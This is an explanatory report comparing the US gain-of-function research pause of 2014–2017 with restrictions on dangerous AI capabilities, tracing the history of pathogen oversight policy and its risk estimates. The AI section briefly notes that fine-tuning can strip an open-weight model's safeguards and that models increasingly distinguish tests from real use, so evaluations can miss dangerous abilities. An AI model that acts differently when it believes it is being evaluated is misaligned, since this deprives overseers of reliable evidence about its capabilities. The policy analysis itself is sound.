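# Restricting specific dangerous AI capabilities: the record of the gain-of-function research pause

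## What it means to restrict one capability

A selective restriction limits one named capability or type of experiment and leaves the rest of the field free to continue. A general pause halts a whole line of development, whatever capability it might produce. The distinction matters most where the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. The US government has selectively restricted experiments with dangerous viruses since 2014. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and more recently some regulators, have begun to place similar restrictions on abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks and helping with biological weapons.

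The funding pause is the main example from biology. From October 2014 to December 2017, the U.S. government withheld new money from certain experiments with influenza and with the SARS and MERS viruses, two coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease. In its published answers to researchers' questions, it said that computer modelling, flu surveillance and tests of naturally occurring viruses could generally continue (U.S. government, 2014). A general pause would have stopped all research on the three viruses.

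In an AI example from April 2026, Anthropic, a US developer, had built a model called Claude Mythos Preview that was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company gave it only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies and held back a public release until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. AI development continued at Anthropic and elsewhere, which a general pause would not have allowed. The case is messier than the biological one because the hacking ability was in the same model as the ability to write ordinary code, so concern about one ability kept the public from using all the others.

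The argument for restricting only specific capabilities is that broad limits also block a lot of useful work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, warns that suppressing all dual-use capabilities (those useful for both good and harmful ends) could impede medicine, public health and defensive research. It recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of whole fields of science. This works only if someone can identify the dangerous work in advance and get the people doing it to comply. Pathogen research has faced both problems for more than a decade.

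### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent, such as a virus or a bacterium, a new or enhanced property. Scientists change an organism's genes and observe the effect on one of its traits. *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) treats such experiments as part of the foundation of microbial genetics. It is a draft by a working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. The working group believes that the vast majority of these experiments raise no significant safety or security concern.

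Much gain-of-function research has nothing to do with making anyone ill. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen et al., 2023) lists bacteria that produce human insulin, viruses that attack tumours, plants that withstand drought, and a COVID-19 vaccine built on a modified adenovirus.

The policy disputes concern the small part of gain-of-function research that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The NSABB working group looked for pathogens that would probably both spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and cause serious illness or death. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate from the early 2000s that about 60 percent of people with H5N1 bird flu died. Yet the virus does not spread easily from person to person, and most human cases follow contact with animals. An experiment that made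 it spread easily between people could create a virus capable of starting an epidemic.

Such a virus could escape a laboratory by accident if a worker caught it and infected others before anyone noticed. Someone could also release it on purpose, or use published results to make it elsewhere. During the funding pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks. Gryphon found that even with the most contagious flu strains, few accidents would set off an outbreak nearby, and most of those outbreaks would not become pandemics. Critics worry about how bad the rare case could be. Few laboratories do this work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the advisory board, estimated that there were perhaps a dozen worldwide in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*.

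The shared name has caused much confusion. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, observed that the term's meaning had changed over time and that no single definition was widely accepted. The confusion also affects arguments about benefits. Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, objected that Goodrum and colleagues had defended risky experiments by pointing to safe ones. He wrote of the adenovirus vaccine that "there was never any concern of a Johnson & Johnson pandemic". The objection is sound, because a restriction that doesn't affect insulin or vaccines should be judged only on the experiments it stops. By the same reasoning, the danger of a few experiments doesn't justify restricting the rest.

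US policy has used several narrower categories:

- Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. US policies have addressed it since 2012.
- Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) is the review system that replaced the funding pause in 2017.
- Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is the category that the government stopped funding under a 2025 executive order and a July 2026 policy. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines it by seven outcomes, among them greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, together with the possibility of serious harm to society.

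### AI models, weights and evaluations

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In training, the network processes very large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The model's abilities come from training rather than from programmers writing them in one by one, and new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

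A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights private and offer access over the internet, which lets them monitor use and refuse requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller body of data and for a particular job. Fine-tuning can therefore undo a restriction that relies on a model refusing dangerous requests, because the model still has the ability to fulfil them.

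Data filtering is an attempt to keep the ability out from the start. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject from the text or sequences on which it trains the model. ("Sequences" here are genetic or protein sequences, the raw material of models built for biology.)

Researchers still understand little of how AI models work inside, so developers and governments learn what a model can do mainly by testing it. These tests are called capability evaluations, and the ones discussed here cover dangerous fields such as cyberattack and biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute began by questioning models in chat, then set them hacking puzzles, and later built simulated attacks with many steps. In 2026 it found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely complete beginners' tasks.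 In biology, *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, found that models already matched or exceeded experts on certain tasks.

A developer or regulator then has to decide which test results call for action. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer or regulator requires specified safeguards. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so an evaluation could miss a dangerous ability.

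### Five questions for any selective restriction

1. What does it cover? The Congressional Research Service notes that a broad definition may catch research that raises no concern, while a narrow one may have little effect. Even a policy that its drafters mean to be narrow can look broad to the people under it. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiologists' society ASM criticises the 2026 policy for defining its categories so broadly that the country would be less able to respond to outbreaks.

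2. Who reviews the work? Often the first reviewer is the person who wants to do it. Self-classification is an arrangement in which the researcher or developer decides first whether the rule applies to its own work. A separate body may see only what others pass on to it, so much depends on referral, the step at which a funding agency passes a project to that body. Under the U.S. government's 2026 policy, the lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls within the restricted categories, and an outside review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. The independence of the reviewer matters too. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a neutral arbiter, and points out that NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has itself run many of the past oversight systems.

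3. Who must comply? A condition on a grant binds only those who take the grant. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Privately funded work mostly falls outside federal policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), apart from a legally binding programme for listed pathogens and toxins.

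4. How does work escape it? Researchers may read a definition in a way that lets an experiment continue, move to a country with looser rules, or find private money. An AI developer outside the restriction can build the same ability, and someone with a copy of the weights can use a model outside its developer's control.

5. Does it lower risk at an acceptable cost? The costs are easier to see. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that a grant for work on a flu strain he describes as low-risk went on hold for a few months. The benefit, an epidemic or attack that never happens, leaves no record. Even the near misses are hard to count, because no single US repository collects reports of laboratory incidents.

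### Where the two fields differ

The US government paid for much of the disputed pathogen research and could stop it by withholding grants. Private companies pay for most leading AI models, so a government that wants to restrict those models usually needs a law, a contract or the company's consent.

A pathogen is a physical agent that someone has to grow, store and contain, and a laboratory can destroy its samples. An AI model is software, so a copy works as well as the original. The difference is smaller for knowledge about pathogens, since a published paper about a virus is as easy to copy as a file of model weights.

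Pathogen rules apply to planned experiments, which reviewers can read about before they begin, but a dangerous AI ability may emerge from general training that nobody designed to produce it. The Congressional Research Service notes that biology experiments can also increase a virus's virulence or transmissibility unintentionally. Still, a virologist who proposes to alter a flu virus at least knows which property to watch, while an AI developer may have to test a finished model for many abilities.

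### Timeline, 2011 to 2026

- 2011: Two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu bring the term "gain of function" into public debate.
- 2012: Influenza researchers voluntarily suspend certain H5N1 experiments. The US government issues its first DURC policy.
- 17 October 2014: The funding pause begins.
- May 2016: The NSABB working group proposes extra review for the small subset of gain-of-function research that could produce a pandemic pathogen.
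- December 2017: The Department of Health and Human Services adopts the P3CO review system, and the funding pause ends.
- May 2024: The White House publishes a single policy to replace the separate DURC and P3CO rules, with effect from May 2025.
- May 2025: Executive Order 14292 suspends federally funded research that might count as DGOF research and calls for a new policy.
- July 2025: NIH announces that it is suspending funding for 40 experiments, as the magazine Reason (2025) reported.
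- 7 April 2026: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies because of its hacking ability.
- 20 July 2026: The White House approves the policy that prohibits federal funding of DGOF research.
- December 2026: The policy's 180-day implementation period is still running. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review bodies.

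## 2011 to 2014: from two bird flu experiments to the funding pause

### Two papers on ferrets

By late 2011 two laboratories had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both studies were subcontracts under an award from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The teams made these viruses, which did not exist in nature, to find genetic markers of spread among mammals. Warmbrod and colleagues note that such markers could help public health surveillance.

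The first dispute was over whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers, since someone might use them as instructions for a weapon. Officials asked the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, which had no legal power to stop publication. According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the board first recommended publishing the papers with certain details removed. In March 2012, after seeing revised drafts, it voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

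Officials handed the drafts to board members in a conference room in Bethesda because a foreign government considered one draft too risky to post or email. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci both argued for publication, Undark reported. Both had a stake in the matter, since Fauci's office at NIH had funded the research. Michael Imperiale, a board member, found the public health case for publication compelling but remembers being exhausted by the decision.

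By then the viruses had already been made, so the board could only debate who should be allowed to read about them. The United States had no general policy on whether such experiments should go ahead. The NSABB had approved a framework for reviewing dual-use research in June 2007, but *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out that no policy followed for almost five years, until the H5N1 papers forced the government to act.

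### The researchers stop by themselves

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to any research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals. They also agreed not to experiment with the live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security*, the signatories worked in the United States, China, Japan, Britain, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Germany, Italy and Canada, so the moratorium covered laboratories beyond the reach of US rules.

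The researchers extended the halt, then themselves decided to end it in January 2013, a year after it began. It was a selective restriction with no enforcement, and its main strength was that the signers included the people who did the disputed work. Shortly before it ended, three leading flu researchers wrote that the conditions for resuming had "been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others.

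The United States was one of the places still waiting. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments expected to make H5N1 spread among mammals by respiratory droplets. A proposal had to satisfy seven conditions, including that no safer method could answer the question and that the laboratory could manage the risks. Epstein considers the first of the seven the most important. It required that the virus be one that natural evolution could produce, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would almost never arise outside a laboratory, research on it protects people against a disease that only the research is likely to cause.

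The framework also moved the final review from the funding agency to the department above it, partly to reduce conflicts of interest like those in the publication dispute. The department could block a project but could not make the agency fund it. The framework applied a strict test to a very small set of experiments. The government's other new policy covered far more research, with a looser test.

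### Fifteen agents and seven effects

That policy, released in March 2012, was the government's first on dual-use research of concern (DURC). The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required closer examination of a project if it involved one of 15 listed agents and researchers could reasonably expect it to have one of seven effects.

Eight of the agents were viruses: highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, Ebola, Marburg, two forms of smallpox, foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, a cattle disease. Five were bacteria, including those that cause anthrax and plague. The last two were botulinum toxin and the bacterial strains that make it. The seven effects were:

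- making the agent more harmful;
- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural reason;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent on the list.

A project that passed both steps counted as DURC only if the funding agency judged that someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious, widespread harm. For DURC projects, the agency worked out a plan with the researcher or institution to reduce the risk. The plan could change the experiment, add safety measures or control how and when the results came out. If milder measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw funding.

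This policy would have covered both ferret studies, since it listed H5N1 among its agents and greater transmissibility among its effects. Epstein describes it as "both broader and shallower" than the problem the NSABB had debated. It also covered anthrax and foot-and-mouth disease, but it set no higher standard for an experiment that might start a pandemic than for one whose misuse would do much less damage.

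A list is practical because a laboratory knows whether it has a particular agent, such as anthrax. All 15 agents were already subject to federal rules on possession and transfer, so institutions were used to keeping track of them. The weakness of a list is its omissions. This one left out SARS and ordinary seasonal flu strains, as well as MERS, which scientists identified only later in 2012. In 2013 another bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China, and the department had to extend its separate H5N1 framework to cover it.

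It could be hard to tell whether the DURC list covered a particular flu virus. After the ferret study, Kawaoka built an H1N1 flu virus from genes similar to those of the 1918 pandemic strain. It spread among mammals and was much more harmful than the natural strain, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The list named the reconstructed 1918 virus, but it is doubtful at best that this entry covered a new virus made to resemble it.

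When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy drafted a second DURC policy, telling universities and other institutions how to oversee the research, one commenter proposed dropping the list of pathogens and using the seven effects alone. *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains that the office kept to a well-defined subset because this kind of oversight would be new to many institutions. The policy also excluded specified weakened strains. An effects-only rule would have closed the gaps left by the list but required every biology laboratory to predict the outcome of its experiments. The government accepted that tradeoff in July 2026, with a policy that Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes as replacing a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research.

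The second policy came out on 24 September 2014 and took effect a year later. It required the lead scientist to make the first assessment of whether work with a listed agent could produce any of the seven effects. An earlier draft had asked scientists only to report such work and left the assessment to an institutional review body of at least five people. Nine of fourteen comments on the question supported giving scientists this role, while four objected that the judgement was subjective or that the scientists lacked the expertise. This was a limited form of self-classification, because scientists still had to send all work with a listed agent to the review body, along with their assessment, and the body could overrule a scientist who thought an experiment harmless. The policy did not send work with unlisted pathogens to the review body.

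### The accidents of 2014

Three accidents in the summer of 2014 turned attention from misuse to laboratory safety. In June, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, may have been exposed to live anthrax. On 1 July, six vials of smallpox virus were found in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus, some 35 years after laboratories should have given up all such samples. Soon afterwards, news broke that the CDC had shipped cultures of a mild bird flu that workers had accidentally contaminated with H5N1, a dangerous flu virus.

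These accidents mattered to the gain-of-function dispute even though none involved an enhanced virus. Defenders of the research relied on the quality of the laboratories, and two of the country's leading institutions had lost track of anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. Shea (2014) told Congress in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* that the CDC's director had acknowledged that people who handle such pathogens every day might grow careless. An enhanced flu virus would need the same daily care, and a mistake with it could have much worse consequences.

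In July the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch helped convene about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium, while others thought that would be too hostile to experimentation. They agreed on a statement urging researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. The group added that the risks and benefits were hard to weigh in advance because results were often unexpected.

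The government's own advisory board, the NSABB, was in no position to settle the matter. It had not met for two years, and that same summer the government dismissed its longest-serving members by email. In October, the White House paused funding before asking the board for advice. The pause was the direct response to the accidents. The September DURC policy is sometimes taken for part of that response, and the White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* does mention the accidents, but the government had already published a draft of the policy in February 2013.

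### The text of the pause

On 17 October 2014, the US government announced that it would withhold new federal money from projects "reasonably anticipated" to give influenza, MERS or SARS viruses "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". Pathogenicity is the ability to cause disease. Almost every phrase in the sentence setting out this restriction was later disputed.

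The phrase "reasonably anticipated" made the pause depend on what results could be foreseen. A researcher who wanted a vaccine but expected to make a more dangerous virus along the way fell under the pause. Shea's briefing for Congress said the moratorium applied where the intent was to enhance a virus, which is a narrower rule than the one the White House wrote. The White House rule also set no minimum, so even a slight increase in danger counted. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" later came up in the dispute over an NIH grant that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan.

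The pause covered three virus groups because all three cause serious disease in people and spread by the respiratory route, so they could cause a pandemic. In the answers it published in November, the U.S. government specified that "influenza" meant any influenza virus, including the mild ones. The pause therefore covered many more flu viruses than the DURC list, but far fewer kinds of pathogen. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu went on hold. He had not proposed to create a new virus and suspects that grant reviewers misunderstood the project.

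"Mammals" included mice as well as people. NIH explained in a statement to the public broadcaster NPR that a virus more harmful to mammals might also be more harmful to humans.

The scope of the pause also depended on where the phrase "via the respiratory route" appeared. In the White House text it comes last and could apply to both pathogenicity and transmissibility. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), released the same day, put it in brackets after "transmissibility". On that reading, the pause covered any increase in the severity of disease, even if the virus spread no better than before.

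The exclusions kept much ordinary work out of the pause. Under the November answers, experiments on isolated genes could continue if they did not produce an infectious virus able to replicate. Modelling, surveillance and tests of natural viruses were exempt unless researchers also expected to make a live virus more dangerous. These boundaries were less clear in the first letters from NIH. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the NSABB that her stop-work order covered projects that included surveillance of circulating flu, as KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported.

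### Contracts, grants and exceptions

The pause worked through the terms of funding, although the public often called it a ban. The government ordered researchers on contracts to stop the covered work, and asked those on grants to stop voluntarily. NIH also refused to pay "continuation funding", the further money that keeps an existing project going. Grant recipients who declined to stop could in principle spend the money they already had, but could not expect more for the covered experiments.

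NIH still welcomed new applications. If the scientists who scored an application noticed possible gain-of-function work, NIH recorded this in a note that did not affect the score. Its program officials then decided whether the pause applied and could steer the applicant towards other experiments. For projects already under way, NIH identified the likely cases and asked the lead scientists to assess whether their work met the criteria. This was a stronger check than letting scientists classify their own work, because NIH chose the cases and made the final decision, but it was again judging research that it had chosen to support.

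The exception was meant to be narrow. The head of the funding agency had to determine in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses that the word "urgently" excluded necessary work that could wait for the new policy. A researcher first contacted the agency's staff, who considered whether the pause covered the experiment and then whether the experiment met the standard for an exception. The request went to the agency's head only after this review.

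### The MERS mouse

The best-documented problem with the wording involved research to make mice sick with MERS. The virus had infected more than 900 people by November 2014 and killed over a third of them. Researchers had no small animal in which to test drugs and vaccines, because MERS does not make ordinary mice sick. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, was altering the virus so that mice would develop a disease like the human one. Kanta Subbarao at NIAID had already made a mouse model for SARS and wanted one for MERS.

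Baric's mouse experiments were gain-of-function research by any reading of the pause, because greater pathogenicity in mammals was enough to qualify. *How a tilt toward safety stopped a scientist's virus research* (MPR News, 2014) reports that when Baric was asked whether he was making the virus more dangerous, he replied, "If you're a mouse, the answer is probably yes". He said it took him ten seconds to realise that the pause would affect most of his laboratory's projects. NIH asked him to stop the mouse experiments, and he did.

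Baric, who had an obvious interest in the matter, argued that the rule treated mouse-adapted viruses as more dangerous to people when they were actually less so. He said that mice do not sneeze, so they do not pass these viruses through the air, and that a virus adapted to mice becomes less able to infect human cells. Imperiale and his fellow microbiologist Arturo Casadevall were more cautious, writing that human viruses "often" lose virulence as they adapt to another species. NIH had included all mammals roughly because there could be exceptions.

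Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at the University of Pittsburgh, had criticised the ferret studies and welcomed the pause, but he accepted the argument. After hearing coronavirus researchers describe their work at a meeting in December, he concluded that it was reasonable to lift the moratorium for the whole field, since nobody was trying to make MERS or SARS more contagious in people. David Relman of Stanford still thought the pause should include the two viruses, but he worried most about an experiment that would help them spread between humans. Baric said he knew of no laboratory attempting this.

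The day after the meeting, researchers including Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland learned that NIH had approved their requests to resume the mouse work, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). The halt had lasted two months. In November 2016 Baric's university announced a mouse model, the first animal model to reproduce the symptoms of human patients, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *UNC researchers create first model of MERS-CoV virus in mouse populations* (2016).

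The exception worked fairly quickly, but it was an odd fit for the mouse studies. It was meant for covered research that was too urgent to wait, whereas Inglesby's reason for releasing these studies was that they did not pose the danger the pause was about. Urgency was easy to argue because MERS was spreading in the Middle East. A study just as safe for people, but on a virus that was not in the news, would have had a weaker claim to an exception.

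### How many projects stopped

NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Shea reported that letters went to at least 14 institutions operating under 18 grants or contracts. NIAID alone had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year, so the pause probably affected less than 2 percent of grants, although the 18 and the 1,008 do not count quite the same thing. By this measure the restriction was selective, but it hardly seemed so to coronavirus specialists, because the 18 projects could include most of a laboratory's work.

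CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reports that NIH had by then allowed five MERS studies and two flu studies to resume, and had told *Science*'s news service that it had not denied any request. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also reports seven exemptions, among 18 affected projects.

Collins gave higher figures when the pause ended in December 2017. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017), he told the *New York Times* that it had affected 21 projects, 10 of which had received exceptions over the years. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* also gave 21 as the number of paused projects. The Blaze (2017), also drawing on the *Times*, split the exceptions into five for flu and five for MERS. The MERS figure matches the one from December 2014, which suggests that the three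 later exceptions all went to flu research.

Both sets of figures can be right. NIH had warned in November 2014 that its figure of 18 was provisional, because its staff were still going through experimental details with the researchers. The figures of 18 and seven probably cover the first two months, and those of 21 and 10 the whole period.

That leaves 11 projects without an exception. Collins told *Science* that they were "probably obsolete" and that researchers who wanted to resume would probably have to reapply from the beginning. On the day the pause ended, officials had not decided what to do about a handful of flu and MERS studies that had been on hold since October 2014, according to the opening of *Science*'s report, reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. If Collins was right, the pause had in effect cancelled about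 half of the projects it affected. The totals do not show whether those projects were the most dangerous or only the least urgent.

### The charge of vagueness

Imperiale and Casadevall (2014), in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens*, made the fullest case against the wording. They objected mainly to the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Flu viruses and coronaviruses store their genes in RNA and copy them inaccurately, with about one mutation in each new copy. Any specialist could reasonably anticipate that some of these mutations would make a virus more dangerous, even in an experiment that only grew it in a dish. Read literally, the pause might cover almost any work with live virus.

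They admitted that this example was somewhat extreme, because a mutant is very unlikely to take over unless the researcher selects for it. Their practical worry was that cautious scientists would stop work the government had never meant to include. Pekosz's experience with seasonal flu and the orders to Schultz-Cherry are better evidence for that worry than the argument about mutations, and they suggest that officials and reviewers also applied the rule too broadly.

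They proposed considering the intent of an experiment. That would have protected a laboratory that merely grew flu virus, but it would not have helped Baric, whose problem was the word "mammals", because he did intend to make MERS more harmful to a mammal. An intent test would also have exempted experiments whose danger was foreseeable but incidental, and an accident with a dangerous virus is just as serious if nobody meant to make the virus dangerous.

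Supporters of the pause mostly defended the decision to stop rather than the wording. Lipsitch called it "common sense to deliberate before you act". He said the issue was the creation of novel, virulent and transmissible agents, not work with dangerous pathogens in general. Inglesby thought the risks "potentially extraordinary". In their view, some overreach was tolerable for a while, since an unnecessary delay would last months and an escaped pandemic virus could kill millions of people. In response to the charge that the wording was vague, the government said funding officers would settle unclear cases with each researcher. This gave scientists someone to ask, but they could not tell from the rule alone whether they were allowed to proceed.

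Even people who accepted the rule had trouble applying it. Kawaoka said that he would comply once he knew which of his projects it affected. His further H5N1 transmission studies also had to stop, although the government had already approved them. Fouchier asked the government for a better definition instead of applying for an exception, so that he could continue the work that was of no concern.

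The case for tolerating a blunt rule depended on its being brief, and Imperiale and Casadevall doubted that it would be, noting that the pause had no end date and that the advisory bodies were slow. The White House planned six months for advice and three for writing the policy, which somewhat reassured Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University who opposed the moratorium. Imperiale and Casadevall were right to doubt that the pause would be brief. It lasted more than three years, until NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted it on 19 December 2017.

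Their other prediction, that young scientists would leave the field, is harder to check. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher, told Undark that she cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015. But she blamed the atmosphere of suspicion after the 2014 accidents, so her case can't be used to separate the pause's effect from that of the accidents.

### Out of reach

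The pause applied to every federal agency, so a researcher whom NIH turned down could not get the same experiment funded by another department. It did not bind scientists with other sources of money, whom the White House could only "encourage" to join in. Epstein notes that extending such policies to privately funded research would take new regulations or legislation.

The force of the pause depended more on who funded the research than on where it was done. Fouchier received stop-work orders in Rotterdam because the United States was paying for his research. If a Dutch or other foreign funder had paid for the same experiments, the pause would only have been a request. Five weeks after the announcement, Shea warned that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions, but there were no cases yet to support this.

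The pause did not cover other pathogens. West Africa was in the middle of an Ebola epidemic in October 2014, and a government spokesperson said there were no plans to add Ebola to the pause. The U.S. government left open the possibility of adding more pathogens later, after consulting the agencies concerned.

The 2014 pause applied to projects expected to give a virus new dangerous properties. It also did not address enhanced viruses already in storage, whereas the voluntary moratorium of 2012 had suspended experiments with the H5N1 viruses that could spread between ferrets. The two papers on those viruses had been in print since 2012.

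## 2014 to 2017: weighing the risks against the benefits

The White House paused funding for gain-of-function research in October 2014 to allow time for a decision based on evidence. It promised a "robust and broad deliberative process" that would end in a new policy. The NSABB was first to advise on how to measure the risks and benefits, and then to recommend how the government should evaluate proposed experiments.

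### Why a year became three

The process took 38 months, partly because each step had to wait for the one before, though Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist who had helped organise the call for restraint, described it as "yearlong" in Scientific American's *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific in March 2015, for $1.1 million, to carry out the assessment, and the NSABB (2015) approved a framework for it on 5 May, almost seven months into the pause. Gryphon's 1,001-page draft was dated 8 December 2015, more than a year into the pause, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The board met to finalise its recommendations on 24 May 2016 (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016).

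That was 19 months into the pause, and another 19 passed before it ended. The White House published its guidance to agencies on 9 January 2017, eleven days before a change of president, and the Department of Health and Human Services did not adopt its review system until December. The study and the board's deliberations took up only the first half of the pause, and researchers with halted projects spent the second half waiting for officials to act on the board's advice.

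### One infection in 500 laboratory-years

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published two months into the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) worked through an example of the calculation they wanted the government to commission. They considered only experiments meant to create flu viruses that are deadly and spread easily among people. They multiplied the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause.

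Federal records listed four infections among workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-highest level of containment, over about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year, or about one infection a year for every 500 laboratories. NIAID, which counted hours instead, had three infections in 634,500 hours of work at its own BSL3 laboratories, or roughly one for every 100 people working full time for a year.

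An infected worker may infect nobody else. One simulation put the chance that such an infection would escape control and spread widely at 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models gave a range of 5 to 60 percent. If a laboratory has a 0.2 percent chance of an infection each year, the wider range implies a chance of 0.01 to about 0.1 percent that it starts a pandemic in a given year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's people. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied that range to a population of 7 billion and assumed that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die. The 60 percent figure is close to the recorded death rate for H5N1. They estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million figure looks like a mistake, since their inputs give about 17 million. Only 17 million fits their final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

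An expected toll is an average over many hypothetical years, nearly all of them without a death. The high estimate is 700 times the low one, and the largest source of that range is the fatality rate, which cannot be estimated from accident records. Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge the numbers. They accepted that better containment and vaccinated staff might lower them, and warned that US accident rates might understate the risk at laboratories elsewhere. Even the low estimate gave them a strong argument, because few people would license a workplace expected to cause 2,000 deaths a year, almost all of them outside the building.

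### Once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that average laboratory safety records did not represent his laboratory in Rotterdam. His staff handled the viruses in airtight cabinets through fixed gloves and worked in pairs with the animals. They were vaccinated against H5N1, and after any possible exposure they took antiviral drugs and went into quarantine. Fouchier estimated numerically how much each precaution reduced the risk.

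| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per worker per year | No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years | Below 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | Divide by 10 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | 65% effective | About 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs | 80% effective | About 1 in 10 million |
| Onward spread, per infection | Lipsitch and Inglesby's range | 5% to 60% |
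| Vaccinated, treated worker sheds less virus | Divide by 100 | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Divide by 2 | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

With ten people in the laboratory, he expected an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

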